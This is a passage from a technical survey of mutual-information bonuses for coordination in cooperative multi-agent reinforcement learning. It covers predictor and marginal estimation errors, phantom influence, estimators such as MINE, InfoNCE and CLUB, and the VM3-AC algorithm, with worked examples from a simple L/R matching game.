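Even without the reward, the MOA helped agents somewhat, presumably because learning to predict others improved the layer it shares with the policy. The robots of Despature and colleagues benefited in a similar way. In the simulated scene with two similar-looking landmarks, the pair brought the box close to the right one in 59% of trials when the follower learned to predict the leader, and in 22% when it did not. With a single landmark, the rates were 44% and 33%, but results varied enough across the three training runs that this smaller difference may be chance. *Transformer World Model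 for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* instead blocks the teammate predictor's gradient from reaching the shared layers, because badly trained teammates act almost at random and the layers would learn from noise. Sharing probably helps more once the teammates have settled into some pattern.

### Before the predictor has learned anything

A new network starts with small, arbitrary preferences among actions. If $q$ initially assigns a match 45% probability in the L/R game, a mismatch earns 0.095 and a match loses 0.105. This incentive is weak, but it leads the agents to mismatch slightly more often. The next round of training then raises the probability $q$ assigns to a mismatch, which increases the bonus for mismatching.

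*The Emergence of Individuality* (2020) uses such a loop deliberately. A classifier predicts which agent produced an observation, each agent receives as a bonus the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct agent, and small initial differences between agents grow into distinct roles. When the bonus is supposed to help with a task, the same loop can lock in behaviour that arose by chance. The task reward of 10 in the L/R game easily outweighs the bonus, but when task rewards are rare, nothing counteracts the loop.

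*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how an undertrained predictor affects performance. A learned model of the environment predicts what would happen to an agent's teammates over the next three steps, given the action the agent took and given other actions it could have taken. The agent earns more reward when these predicted futures differ more. This reward is not mutual information, but it depends on a learned predictor in the same way.

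Yu and colleagues tested the bonus in a StarCraft battle of five marines against six. The team won 90.5% of battles without the bonus, 95.6% with the bonus and a fully trained model, and 86.8% with the bonus and a model trained only a quarter as often. A poor predictor was therefore worse than no bonus, even though MAGIC shrinks the bonus after steps that turn out badly for the team. The undertrained model's predicted differences were barely better than chance at identifying the actions that mattered. Adding heavy noise to a well-trained model also lowered the win rate, to 82.4%.

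One remedy is to let the predictor learn before relying on it fully. Jaques and colleagues increased the influence weight gradually, so the bonus stayed small while the predictor learned. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) is stricter and keeps the social part of the learning rule switched off for a set number of steps. During that time, its agents learn a model of their own rewards, which they use to estimate what they would have earned in another agent's place.

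The learning algorithm also treats the estimates as constants afterwards, so the social term cannot change the model. The influence reward needs the same precaution, because if the algorithm could adjust the MOA to increase the KL divergence, it would learn to exaggerate the agent's influence.

VM3-AC uses the gradient of $\ln q$ directly, and Kim and colleagues had to decide which gradients to trust. For each pair of agents, their objective contains $\ln q(a_i\mid a_j)$, which predicts agent $i$'s action from its partner's, and $\ln q(a_j\mid a_i)$, which predicts the partner's action from agent $i$'s. Both could train agent $i$'s policy. With the fixed-spread Gaussian, the gradient of $\ln q(a_i\mid a_j)$ is

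$$\nabla_{a_i}\ln q(a_i\mid a_j) = \frac{\mu(a_j)-a_i}{\sigma^2}$$

which pulls agent $i$'s action straight towards whatever the predictor currently expects, right or wrong. The gradient of $\ln q(a_j\mid a_i)$ reaches agent $i$ only through the predictor's input. If the predictor has not yet learned to use that input, the gradient is close to zero. Kim and colleagues pass gradients only through $\ln q(a_j\mid a_i)$, on the grounds that $\ln q(a_i\mid a_j)$ is more sensitive to errors early in training. Both terms still count in the value function, so a bad early prediction can still mislead the agents about which states are worth reaching.

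### Partners who keep changing

Researchers often recommend modelling other agents to deal with non-stationarity. The survey *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains that an agent which models the others separately from the environment can better predict their behaviour and is less affected by their changes. When the model also produces the reward, the predictor has the same difficulty, because it must keep up with partners whose policies change at every update.

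Suppose the L/R pair switches from matching in 90% of rounds to matching in 10%. The mutual information is unchanged, but a predictor that still predicts 90% matching gives an average reward of −1.39 per round and rewards the pair for going back to matching. If the pair had instead been mismatching and was just learning to match, the outdated predictor would penalise the improvement.

Cuervo and Alzate (2020), in *Emergent cooperation through mutual information maximization*, trained ten agents to harvest apples from a common field. Each agent has a policy, a predictor and a separate network that estimates the mutual information, and each of the three depends on the others. When all three changed at the same rate, learning often failed to converge. Cuervo and Alzate recommend updating the predictor at least as often as the estimator, and both more often than the policy. In their settings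 the predictor also had five times the policy's learning rate and made twice as many passes over each batch of data. They don't report how often training failed, so how much slower the policy needs to be is an open question. Slowing the policy also makes training longer.

Unusually, their predictor outputs a 16-number summary of what the agent will see of its neighbours at the next step. The summary has the same length however many neighbours there are, so agents can in principle join or leave. But Cuervo and Alzate point out that each arrival or departure changes the joint behaviour that the predictor has learned, and they did not test whether the predictor could adapt.

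Kim and colleagues' VM3-AC reuses stored experience. To avoid training $q$ on actions from outdated policies, it samples new actions from the current policies in the stored states, which requires access to every agent's policy during training. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the predictor does not take the other agents' actions as input. It learns from data that the current policies generate, so its predictions average over what the other agents currently tend to do and become outdated when those agents change.

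### Behaviour that the predictor finds easy

The bound equals the mutual information minus the KL gap, so agents can raise their reward by making their actions more dependent on each other or by moving towards behaviour that $q$ already models well.

If a partner passes an obstacle on the left (−1) or the right (+1) at random, whatever agent $i$ does, with a small scatter of 0.25 around each route, the mutual information is zero. A Gaussian $q$ with a spread of 0.25 does best by predicting the middle, 0, and is always wrong by about 1. This error lowers the bound by 8 nats, the extra entropy of having two routes raises it by 0.69, and the bound is −7.3. If the partner always goes right, the mutual information and the bound are both zero. The bonus therefore rises by 7.3 nats when the partner gives up a route, although the agents are no more coordinated than before. A $q$ that could represent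 two routes would not create this incentive.

The same preference can keep agents from exploring. Work on single agents that learn a set of distinct skills shows how. In that work, a network called a discriminator plays the part of $q$ and guesses from the state which skill the agent is using. According to *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025), the agent earns up to $\ln K$ with $K$ skills, or 2.08 nats with eight, in a familiar state that identifies the skill. It earns about zero in a state it has never visited, because the discriminator has not been trained on that state. The agent's reward therefore drops as soon as it leaves familiar states, even if the task's reward lies further on. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) calls this pessimistic exploration and adds a reward for visiting states where the discriminator is uncertain for lack of data, so that the visits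 supply that data. The argument should carry over to teammates, since $q$ has not been trained on new joint behaviours either.

Two agents can also become easy for each other to predict but hard for anyone else to work with. Fernando and colleagues trained agents on a circular track, and the agents learned that imitating and being imitated earned the most reward. Their policies were specific to their partner, and the researchers did not expect them to work with a different one.

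Some tasks, however, need predictable agents. Ma and colleagues give the example of agents that must cover several goals between them. If one agent reliably heads for the nearest goal, its neighbour can count on that and look for another. A bonus for being easy to predict helps in this task, but would hurt in one where the agents still have to find out what works.

*Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that nearly all methods which add a bonus to the task's reward use the same fixed weight for every agent throughout training, whether or not that agent's bonus is reliable. Lowering the weight for an unreliable $q$ requires measuring its reliability, which the prediction loss alone does not reveal. Yu and colleagues found it more useful to check whether the model could tell actions with large effects from actions with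 small ones. Moderate noise in the model raised its prediction error almost fourfold, but the model still separated the two kinds of action fairly well, and the team won 91.5% of its battles, slightly more than with no bonus.

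## The marginal: averaging out the other agent, and what goes wrong when this is approximated

The bonus for one step subtracts $\ln p(a_j\mid s)$, the log of agent $j$'s marginal. Without this term, agents earn the most by never varying their behaviour. The L/R game shows the difference, assuming a predictor that has learned each pair's behaviour exactly:

| Joint behaviour | Average of $\ln q$ alone | Average of $\ln q - \ln p$ |
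|---|---|---|
| Both always pick L | 0 | 0 |
| Each picks L half the time, and they match in 90% of rounds | −0.325 | 0.368 |
| Each picks at random, independently | −0.693 | 0 |

Once the marginal is subtracted, the pair that always picks L earns no more than a pair choosing at random. In the game with the −100 penalty, a bonus of $\ln q$ alone would also make it harder for independent learners to leave Y, because any move towards the payoff of 10 would at first make them less predictable.

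### Averaging over the actions not taken

Agent $j$ always responds to one particular action, so nobody observes its marginal directly. The marginal is a sum over everything agent $i$ might have done:

$$p(a_j\mid s)=\sum_{a}\pi_i(a\mid s)\,p(a_j\mid a,s)$$

Jaques and colleagues compute the marginal by feeding counterfactual actions, which agent $i$ could have taken but did not, into agent $j$'s policy and averaging the resulting probabilities.

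The weights have to be agent $i$'s own policy. In the copying example, where agent $i$ picks L in 90% of rounds and agent $j$ usually copies it, agent $j$'s marginal for L is 0.82. If the designer weighted L and R equally, the marginal would be 0.5, and agent $i$ would earn 0.368 for either action. It would earn this even if it always picked L, in which case the true mutual information is zero. Equal weights measure how much agent $i$ could affect agent $j$ by acting at random, which is closer to empowerment than to influence under the current policies.

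The average must also hold fixed everything else that agent $j$ acts on. Jaques and colleagues condition on agent $j$'s recurrent memory as well as its current observation. Otherwise, if both agents were still reacting to an earlier event in the episode, their shared history would count as influence.

With a handful of actions the sum is cheap. With continuous actions, such as velocities, the designer has to sample some counterfactuals and average over those. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, showed that the direction of the error then depends on a small detail. If the average includes the action agent $i$ really took, the estimate is too low on average, and if it leaves that action out, the estimate is too high. The L/R game, where the true value is 0.368, shows how large the error can be when agent $j$'s policy is known exactly:

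| Sampled counterfactuals | Real action included | Real action left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.879 |
| 9 | 0.335 | 0.408 |

With only one sample, leaving out the real action gives an estimate above the game's maximum of 0.693.

### How an approximate marginal breaks the bound

Often the designer cannot consult agent $j$'s policy at all and trains two models. One is the predictor $q(a_j\mid a_i,s)$, and the other is a model $m(a_j\mid s)$ of the marginal, fitted to agent $j$'s actions without looking at agent $i$'s. Leaving the state out of the notation, the log ratio for one pair of actions splits into three parts:

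$$\ln\frac{q(a_j\mid a_i)}{m(a_j)} = \ln\frac{p(a_j\mid a_i)}{p(a_j)} - \ln\frac{p(a_j\mid a_i)}{q(a_j\mid a_i)} + \ln\frac{p(a_j)}{m(a_j)}$$

Averaging over the pairs that the agents really produce gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{q(a_j\mid a_i)}{m(a_j)}\right] = I(A_i;A_j) - \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid a_i)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid a_i)\big)\Big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a_j)\,\|\,m(a_j)\big)$$

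The predictor's error lowers the average bonus, and the marginal's error raises it. *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020) uses this relationship to show that the estimate is an upper bound on the mutual information whenever the marginal's error is at least as large as the predictor's. In practice a designer knows neither error, and so cannot tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

In the L/R game each agent picks L half the time. Suppose the predictor is exact but $m$ gives L a probability of 0.8. The error in the marginal then raises the average bonus by 0.223, from the correct 0.368 to 0.591. If $m$ gives L a probability of 0.9, the average bonus is 0.879, which is more than two agents with two actions can share. If $m$ gives L a probability of 0.8 and the predictor gives matches a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.9, the errors partly cancel and the average is 0.475, which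 looks plausible although both models are wrong.

Inflation does harm mainly because it adds different amounts to different actions. With $m$ at 0.8 for L, a match on L earns ln(0.9/0.8) = 0.118 and a match on R earns ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.504. This gives the agents an incentive to move towards R, whose probability $m$ underestimates. If they end up always picking R and the predictor learns this, they earn ln(1/0.2) = 1.609 per round until $m$ adjusts, even though their actions have no mutual information.

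An out-of-date marginal rewards any change in agent $j$'s habits, because the new actions have low probability under it. An out-of-date predictor usually penalises such changes, as the previous section described.

Some designers outside multi-agent learning fix $m$ in advance, often as a standard Gaussian, instead of training it. Cheng and colleagues note that the resulting estimates are badly biased. The consequence is worse for agents, because fixing $m$ can bring back the collapse that the marginal was supposed to prevent. If $m$ is fixed at equal probabilities, $-\ln m$ is a constant, and the bonus is $\ln q$ plus that constant. Two agents that always pick L would then receive 0.693 per round, the highest possible amount.

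A check follows from *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019). The ratio $q/m$ should average one over pairs in which the two actions are independent. If it does, the average bonus on real pairs cannot exceed the mutual information. In the L/R game with an exact predictor and $m$ at 0.8 for L, the ratio averages 1.56 over independent pairs, so the bound fails.

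### Averaging the predictor itself

The designer can avoid the problem by not training a marginal at all and averaging the predictor over agent $i$'s policy, as in step 4 of the training loop. The true marginal is the same average with $p$ in place of $q$. KL divergence is jointly convex, which means that mixing several pairs of distributions with the same weights cannot increase the average divergence between them. So

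$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\sum_a \pi_i(a)\,p(\cdot\mid a)\,\Big\|\,\sum_a\pi_i(a)\,q(\cdot\mid a)\Big)\;\le\;\sum_a\pi_i(a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

The left side is the marginal's error and the right side is the predictor's. The marginal's error never adds more to the average bonus than the predictor's error subtracts, so the average bonus remains a lower bound on the mutual information. Poole and colleagues reach the same bound by treating $\ln q$ as a scoring function and dividing by its average.

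In the copying example, suppose the predictor expects agent $j$ to copy 70% of the time when the true rate is 90%. Averaging the predictor gives L a marginal probability of 0.66 instead of the true 0.82. The predictor's error lowers the average bonus by 0.116 and the marginal's error raises it by 0.064, so the average bonus is 0.094 instead of the true 0.146. With the exact marginal it would be 0.030. The averaged predictor is therefore the better choice even when the true marginal is available, because its error offsets part of the predictor's error.

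The guarantee depends on three conditions. The weights must be the probabilities from the policy that produced agent $i$'s actions, so data from an earlier policy needs that policy's probabilities. The predictor and the policy must condition on the same information. The designer must score the action that agent $j$ actually took.

### Phantom influence

The last condition is easy to break. When an agent computes the influence reward entirely from its own model of other agents, the reward is

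$$\sum_{a_j} q(a_j\mid a_i,s)\,\ln\frac{q(a_j\mid a_i,s)}{\sum_a\pi_i(a\mid s)\,q(a_j\mid a,s)}$$

This formula averages over actions drawn from the model and never uses agent $j$'s real action, so the result is the influence agent $i$ would have if the model were correct.

Suppose two agents each choose L or R independently with equal probability, but the model predicts that their actions match with probability 0.9. Scoring the actions they actually take gives a reward of 0.588 in the half of rounds that match and −1.609 in the other half, an average of −0.511. The negative average shows that the model is wrong. The KL divergence computed inside the model is 0.368 in every round, the same reward a pair that really matched 90% of the time would get, so agent $i$ is rewarded for influence that does not exist.

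Small errors have the same effect, because a KL divergence is never negative, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. If the model has learned the match rate of two independent agents from ten rounds, the KL divergence computed from it averages 0.053 nats. Scoring the model on the same ten rounds would also give 0.053, as the previous section showed, but the KL divergence adds that amount to the reward on new rounds too.

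Phantom influence partly corrects itself. If the model wrongly predicts that some action has a large effect, agent $i$ will take that action more often, and the model will receive more data on what agent $j$ does afterwards. The correction works only if the model learns faster than the agent moves on to other states where the model is wrong. How much harm phantom influence does in practice isn't clear, since nobody seems to have measured it separately. The closest evidence comes from MAGIC. Its bonus also comes entirely from a model's predictions, and it did worse than no bonus when the model was undertrained.

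When Jaques and colleagues let agents consult each other's true policies, which rules out phantom influence, their search for the best settings selected the log ratio in Harvest and the Jensen-Shannon divergence in Cleanup. When agents had to rely on their own models of each other, it selected the KL divergence in both games. Perhaps the KL divergence's lower noise mattered more than the risk of phantom influence. This is weak evidence, because the search varied several other settings at the same time.

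Song and Ermon tested mutual information estimators on pairs of images. Those that fit separate probability models did badly when the true mutual information was low, and did not give zero for independent images. Agents that are far apart or busy with different jobs share little information, so a bonus of this kind probably has a low true value most of the time.

### Shuffling pairs instead of modelling them

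Other estimators need neither a predictor nor a model of the marginal. They get independent pairs by taking a batch of real pairs and shuffling one side, so that agent $i$'s action from one round sits next to agent $j$'s action from another. A network $T$, usually called a critic, then learns to give high scores to real pairs and low scores to shuffled ones. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced the best-known version, MINE. It uses the Donsker-Varadhan bound, which holds for any bounded $T$:

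$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[T(x,y)\big]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[e^{T(x,y)}\big]$$

In the L/R game, the best possible critic scores a match at 0.588 and a mismatch at −1.609. These scores average 0.368 over real pairs. Their exponentials, 1.8 and 0.2, average 1 over shuffled pairs, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The bound is therefore 0.368, which is the true mutual information.

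Shuffling suits data that are hard to model, such as images, but it causes a problem for agents. Rounds in a batch come from different states, so shuffling across them breaks the link between each action and its state as well as the link between the two agents. In the example of the lamp that two agents both follow, shuffling across all rounds gives 0.368, and the bonus rewards the agents for dependence that comes entirely from the lamp. To measure conditional mutual information, the designer has to shuffle only among rounds where the lamp showed the same thing, which is difficult in a large environment because almost no state occurs twice.

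Cuervo and Alzate tried to approximate a sample from the marginal with a predictor, which estimates what an agent will see of its neighbours after each action the agent could take. They use the average of these estimates as the sample. The average gives every action equal weight, whatever the agent's policy. It also averages outcomes rather than probabilities. If a neighbour goes left half the time and right half the time, the average outcome is the middle, where the neighbour never is. A critic could learn to tell real outcomes from these averages even if the agents had no effect on each other, and the mutual information estimate would then wrongly indicate dependence.

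*PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) avoids the difficulty by measuring the mutual information between the state and the team's joint action. The state is then one of the two variables, so shuffling across states is correct. This quantity can also be much larger. Two agents with eight actions each can share at most $\ln 8 = 2.08$ nats, but five such agents whose actions follow the state closely can share up to 10.4 nats with it.

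### Limits of the shuffled estimates

With a finite batch, MINE's estimate of the Donsker-Varadhan bound tends to be too high, because MINE subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which is too low on average when the sample is small. Poole and colleagues conclude that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information. A similar bound by Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan removes this bias by taking out the logarithm, but its estimates can be extremely noisy. Song and Ermon proved that with $n$ shuffled pairs and a perfect critic, their variance is at least $(e^{I}-1)/n$. With 128 pairs, the standard deviation is therefore at least 0.06 nats for the L/R game, about a sixth of the true value, and at least 16 nats for PMIC's 10.4 nats.

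InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, is less noisy. It compares the score of each real pair with the average score over a batch of $n$ pairs that includes the real one:

$$I(X;Y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{e^{T(x,y)}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}e^{T(x_k,y)}}\right]$$

The real pair is part of the average in the denominator, so with a batch of $n$ pairs the ratio cannot exceed $n$ and the estimate cannot exceed $\ln n$. A batch of 128 pairs caps the estimate at 4.85 nats, which is ample for the actions of two agents, but reaching 10.4 nats would take a batch of 32,768.

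McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a limit of this kind applies to every method that makes no assumptions about the data. If a lower bound computed from $N$ samples holds with 99% confidence for every possible distribution, it will almost always be at most $2\ln N+5$, which is 14.7 nats for 128 samples. The limit exists because rare events can dominate the average of an exponential. An event with probability $1/N$ has at least a one in four chance of not appearing in $N$ samples, so a high-confidence bound has to allow for events that the sample missed. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' claimed proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples.

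They then tested several estimators on artificial data with known mutual information, using 128 samples per training step and each method's most favourable settings. The difference-of-entropies estimator in the last column trains one model of a variable given the other and a separate model of that variable alone, like $q$ and $m$. All values are in nats.

| True value | MINE | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
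|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

The difference of entropies, which is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound, was by far the most accurate estimator. That is a point in favour of a separately trained marginal, but the test is limited evidence about learning agents, because its data never changed during training and agents keep changing their behaviour. In a second test, on pairs of translated sentences and related news articles, the same estimator gave between −1.6 and −1.9 nats for shuffled pairs, whose true mutual information should be close to zero. An error of that size is trivial compared with the 83 nats it estimated for the real article pairs, but it is nearly as large as the 2.08 nats that two agents with eight actions each can share at most, so it would obscure the signal between them.

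*ML-PWS* (2025) estimates the mutual information between whole experimental time series. Its estimate is a special case of the Donsker-Varadhan bound, and it computes the two averages differently from MINE and InfoNCE. ML-PWS might suit interacting agents, since their influence on each other can build up over many steps, but its test cases don't include agents that learn.

### An upper bound

All of these methods aim at a lower bound, which is what a designer needs when rewarding dependence. To discourage dependence safely the designer needs an upper bound, so that pushing the estimate down also pushes the true value down. The estimator of Cheng and colleagues, CLUB, compares the log-probability of real pairs with that of shuffled ones:

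$$I_{\text{CLUB}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\ln p(a_j\mid a_i)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[\ln p(a_j\mid a_i)\big]$$

In the L/R game this gives −0.325 + 1.204 = 0.879. If the agents match in 99% of rounds instead of 90%, it gives 2.25, while the true value is 0.637. CLUB would be a poor bonus because it grows without limit as agents become more rigid. PMIC uses it only as a penalty, with another estimator as the reward.

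When a learned $q$ replaces the true probabilities, CLUB is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. But it has a useful property that the other estimators lack. If the agents are independent, real and shuffled pairs have the same distribution, and the two averages cancel whatever $q$ predicts. CLUB cannot produce phantom influence on average. For the L/R game, the three ways of using a predictor that expects 90% matches compare as follows:

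| Average estimate | Agents match in 90% of rounds | Agents choose independently |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions scored against the averaged predictor | 0.368 | −0.511 |
| KL divergence inside the model | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| CLUB | 0.879 | 0 |
| True mutual information | 0.368 | 0 |

### The softplus objective

Cuervo and Alzate's method and PMIC both train their critic with the softplus function, $\mathrm{sp}(z)=\ln(1+e^z)$. As Li and colleagues write it, the critic maximises

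$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\mathrm{sp}(-T)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\big[\mathrm{sp}(T)\big]$$

The paper attributes this formula to MINE and describes it as a lower bound on mutual information. MINE uses a different formula, the Donsker-Varadhan bound, and this one does not estimate mutual information in nats. Softplus is always positive, so both terms are negative and so is their sum. Mutual information is never negative, so the formula is a lower bound only in the trivial sense that any negative number is.

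The objective measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real and shuffled pairs. This is the average of the KL divergences of the two distributions from their equal mixture, and it never exceeds 0.693. With the best possible critic, the objective equals twice the divergence minus $2\ln 2$. In the L/R game, it is −1.183 for the pair that matches in 90% of rounds and −1.386 for independent agents. For the matching pair, the divergence is 0.102 and the mutual information is 0.368.

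Using the Jensen-Shannon divergence in place of mutual information hardly matters when dependence is weak. The divergence is then roughly a quarter to a third of the mutual information, and the weight $\beta$ can compensate for the difference in scale, although a weight tuned for one measure won't suit the other. The substitution matters more when dependence is strong, because the divergence levels off. In PMIC, the state and joint action can share many nats of information, and near the ceiling the objective barely distinguishes strong dependence from very strong dependence. Using the objective exactly as written as a reward would also penalize the agents at every step, which gives them a reason to end an episode early if they can.

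Cuervo and Alzate's formula has an extra minus sign in its first term. With that sign, the critic could raise the formula's value without limit by giving every pair a large negative score, so it is probably a misprint. The critic's inputs are a more serious problem. It receives the probabilities that an agent assigns to its actions, not the action it took, and the agent's observations and memory determine those probabilities. Once the observations and memory are known, the probabilities add no information about the neighbours, so even a perfect estimator would not be measuring the conditional mutual information between actions.

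The softplus objective is useful for training the critic. Poole and colleagues found that training with it is more stable than training directly on Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan's bound, and that the resulting log ratios are just as accurate. They therefore train the critic with softplus, then insert its scores into that bound to get an estimate in nats. In the L/R game, the best softplus critic scores a match at 0.588 and a mismatch at −1.609, which are the pointwise mutual information values, so a designer could use the critic's scores as the bonus instead of the softplus objective.

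## Correlating simultaneous actions: action order, time lags and shared random signals

The estimators in the previous section measure dependence that already exists. When agents act simultaneously, each following its own policy, their actions are independent given the state, so a designer who wants to reward coordination between these actions must first link them.

### Why simultaneous choices earn nothing

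When each policy depends on the state alone, the joint distribution is a product:

$$p(a_i,a_j\mid s)=\pi_i(a_i\mid s)\,\pi_j(a_j\mid s)$$

Dividing by $\pi_i(a_i\mid s)$ shows that $p(a_j\mid a_i,s)$ equals $\pi_j(a_j\mid s)$, which is also agent $j$'s marginal. The log ratio is therefore $\ln 1 = 0$ for every pair of actions, not just on average. If the marginal comes from the same learned predictor, the predictor can't raise the average bonus above zero, because its errors can only lower it.

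The same independence limits what agents can do together. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Signal Instructed Coordination in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two cars at a junction. Ideally, A goes and B stops half the time, and B goes and A stops the other half. If the cars choose independently, A going with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, these outcomes have probabilities $p(1-q)$ and $q(1-p)$. For these to be equal, $p$ must equal $q$. Each probability is then at most a quarter, so the cars both go or both stop at least half the time.

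In a fully cooperative game this need not matter, because the agents could use a fixed arrangement, such as car A always going first, which needs no randomness. *MAVEN* notes that agents acting separately can solve any cooperative task if they see the full state and their networks are flexible enough. Correlation matters more while the agents are still exploring. In the game with the −100 penalty, X averages −30 with a partner exploring at random, but it would average 10 if both agents always tried the same letter at the same time. Correlation also helps against opponents who exploit predictable teams, and in games with individual payoffs, where a fixed arrangement may always favour the same agent.

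### Acting in turn, or measuring a step later

One way to create dependence is to let one agent act first and show its action to the other. Jaques and colleagues did this in the basic version of their influence reward, and the earlier copying example works the same way. Agent $j$'s policy becomes $\pi_j(a_j\mid a_i,s)$, so the mutual information can be positive. However, the designer has to decide who leads and who follows, and the follower has to wait. Most methods for decentralized execution assume that agents act at the same time, without seeing each other's choices first.

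When each agent has its own model of the others, the agents do not have to act in a set order. This version measures how agent $i$'s action at time $t$ affects agent $j$'s action at time $t+1$, so the reward depends on $I(A_i^t;A_j^{t+1}\mid S_t)$. Kim and colleagues object that this differs from the dependence between simultaneous actions. For example, wolves surrounding their prey have to move at the same time, and a wolf that reacts to its neighbour's last move arrives a step late.

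In the L/R game, a reward for lagged mutual information can favor the pair that coordinates worse. Suppose agent 1 picks L or R at random each round, and agent 2 copies agent 1's previous choice 90% of the time. The lagged mutual information is 0.368 nats, but their actions in the same round are independent, so they match half the time and earn 5 on average. Now suppose agent 1 repeats its previous choice in 95% of rounds and agent 2 copies as before. The pair matches in 86% of rounds and earns 8.6, but the lagged mutual information, given the previous round, falls to 0.080 nats because agent 1's choice has become easy to guess. The second pair still has the higher total reward unless the weight $\beta$ on the lagged mutual information exceeds about 12.5.

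The lagged reward suits tasks in which agents respond to each other over time, such as taking turns.

### A shared random signal

The third approach gives every agent the same random input $z$, the shared latent variable, which has nothing to do with the state. Each agent still acts alone, from a policy $\pi_i(a_i\mid s,z)$. To an observer who cannot see the signal, the joint behaviour is an average of products:

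$$p(a_1,\dots,a_N\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_1(a_1\mid s,z)\cdots\pi_N(a_N\mid s,z)\big]$$

When agents share a random signal, their joint action distribution, averaged over the signal, need not be a product of their individual distributions, so the mutual information between their actions can be positive. For example, two cars, A and B, can coordinate with a shared coin: on heads A goes and B stops, and on tails the reverse. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) shows that if a joint behaviour is a mixture of $K$ product distributions, $\lceil\log_2 K\rceil$ shared random bits are enough to reproduce it exactly. Chen and colleagues prove that if every agent sees the state, a rich enough signal lets separate agents reproduce any joint policy of a single controller, by assigning a value of the signal to each joint action. The signal contains no information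 about the state, so if only one car can see a pedestrian, the other cannot learn of the pedestrian from the coin.

The mutual information has to leave the signal out. As with the lamp earlier, it returns to zero once the calculation conditions on $z$. The predictor must not receive the signal as an input, and the marginal has to average over it:

$$\tilde\pi_j(a_j\mid s)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\pi_j(a_j\mid s,z)\big]$$

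The signal also limits the reward, because two actions linked only through $z$ cannot share more information than $z$ contains. A single coin flip therefore allows at most 0.693 nats.

### The objective of VM3-AC

Kim and colleagues based their algorithm, variational maximum mutual information multi-agent actor-critic (VM3-AC), on this idea. The "actor" is the policy.

Kim and colleagues average the lower bound derived earlier over the two directions of prediction:

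$$I(A_i;A_j\mid s)\ge\tfrac12\Big\{H(A_i\mid s)+H(A_j\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(a_j\mid a_i,s)+\ln q(a_i\mid a_j,s)\big]\Big\}$$

They add these bounds over all pairs of agents and collect the terms that involve agent $i$. Its objective is

$$\hat J^i=\mathbb{E}\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r_t+\beta H(A_t^i\mid s_t)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j\ne i}\big[\ln q(a_t^i\mid a_t^j,s_t)+\ln q(a_t^j\mid a_t^i,s_t)\big]\Big)$$

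The first term is the task's reward. The entropy term rewards agent $i$ for varying its actions, as in the single-agent method soft actor-critic, and the last term rewards the agents for being predictable to each other. The last two terms together favour agents that vary their actions together, which Kim and colleagues call correlated exploration.

The objective gives entropy more weight than the bound does, because it counts each agent's entropy $N$ times, while the sum of the pairwise bounds counts it $N-1$ times. The difference is an ordinary entropy bonus of weight $\beta/N$, which rewards randomness whether or not the agents coordinate. The entropy weight is 100% larger than the bound implies with two agents and 33% larger with four.

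### Modified policy iteration

Policy iteration alternates between estimating how good the current policy is and improving it. Kim and colleagues change the estimates to include the entropy and prediction terms. Writing $\boldsymbol a$ for the joint action, the value of a state to agent $i$ is

$$V_i(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[Q_i(s,\boldsymbol a)-\beta\ln\tilde\pi_i(a_i\mid s)+\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{j\ne i}\ln\big(q(a_i\mid a_j,s)\,q(a_j\mid a_i,s)\big)\Big]$$

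and the value of a joint action in that state is

$$Q_i(s,\boldsymbol a)=r(s,\boldsymbol a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_i(s')\big]$$

Evaluation starts from any guess for $Q_i$ and applies the two formulas repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge. With $\gamma=0.99$, a hundred passes reduce the largest error to at most 37% of its initial value.

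In the improvement step, agent $i$ chooses the policy and predictor that maximise the bracketed expression, while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Kim and colleagues prove that this step does not lower the value to agent $i$ of any state and joint action. The guarantee covers only one agent's update at a time and that agent's own objective. Even when agents share the task reward, each agent's objective has its own entropy and prediction terms, so one agent's improvement can lower another's value. The proof also assumes exact maximisation, which neural networks do not achieve.

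The practical version follows soft actor-critic. Each agent has two action-value networks and uses the lower of their estimates to counteract overestimation. Each policy's only inputs are its agent's observation and the signal, a vector of eight or ten numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution at every step.

### The entropy shortcut

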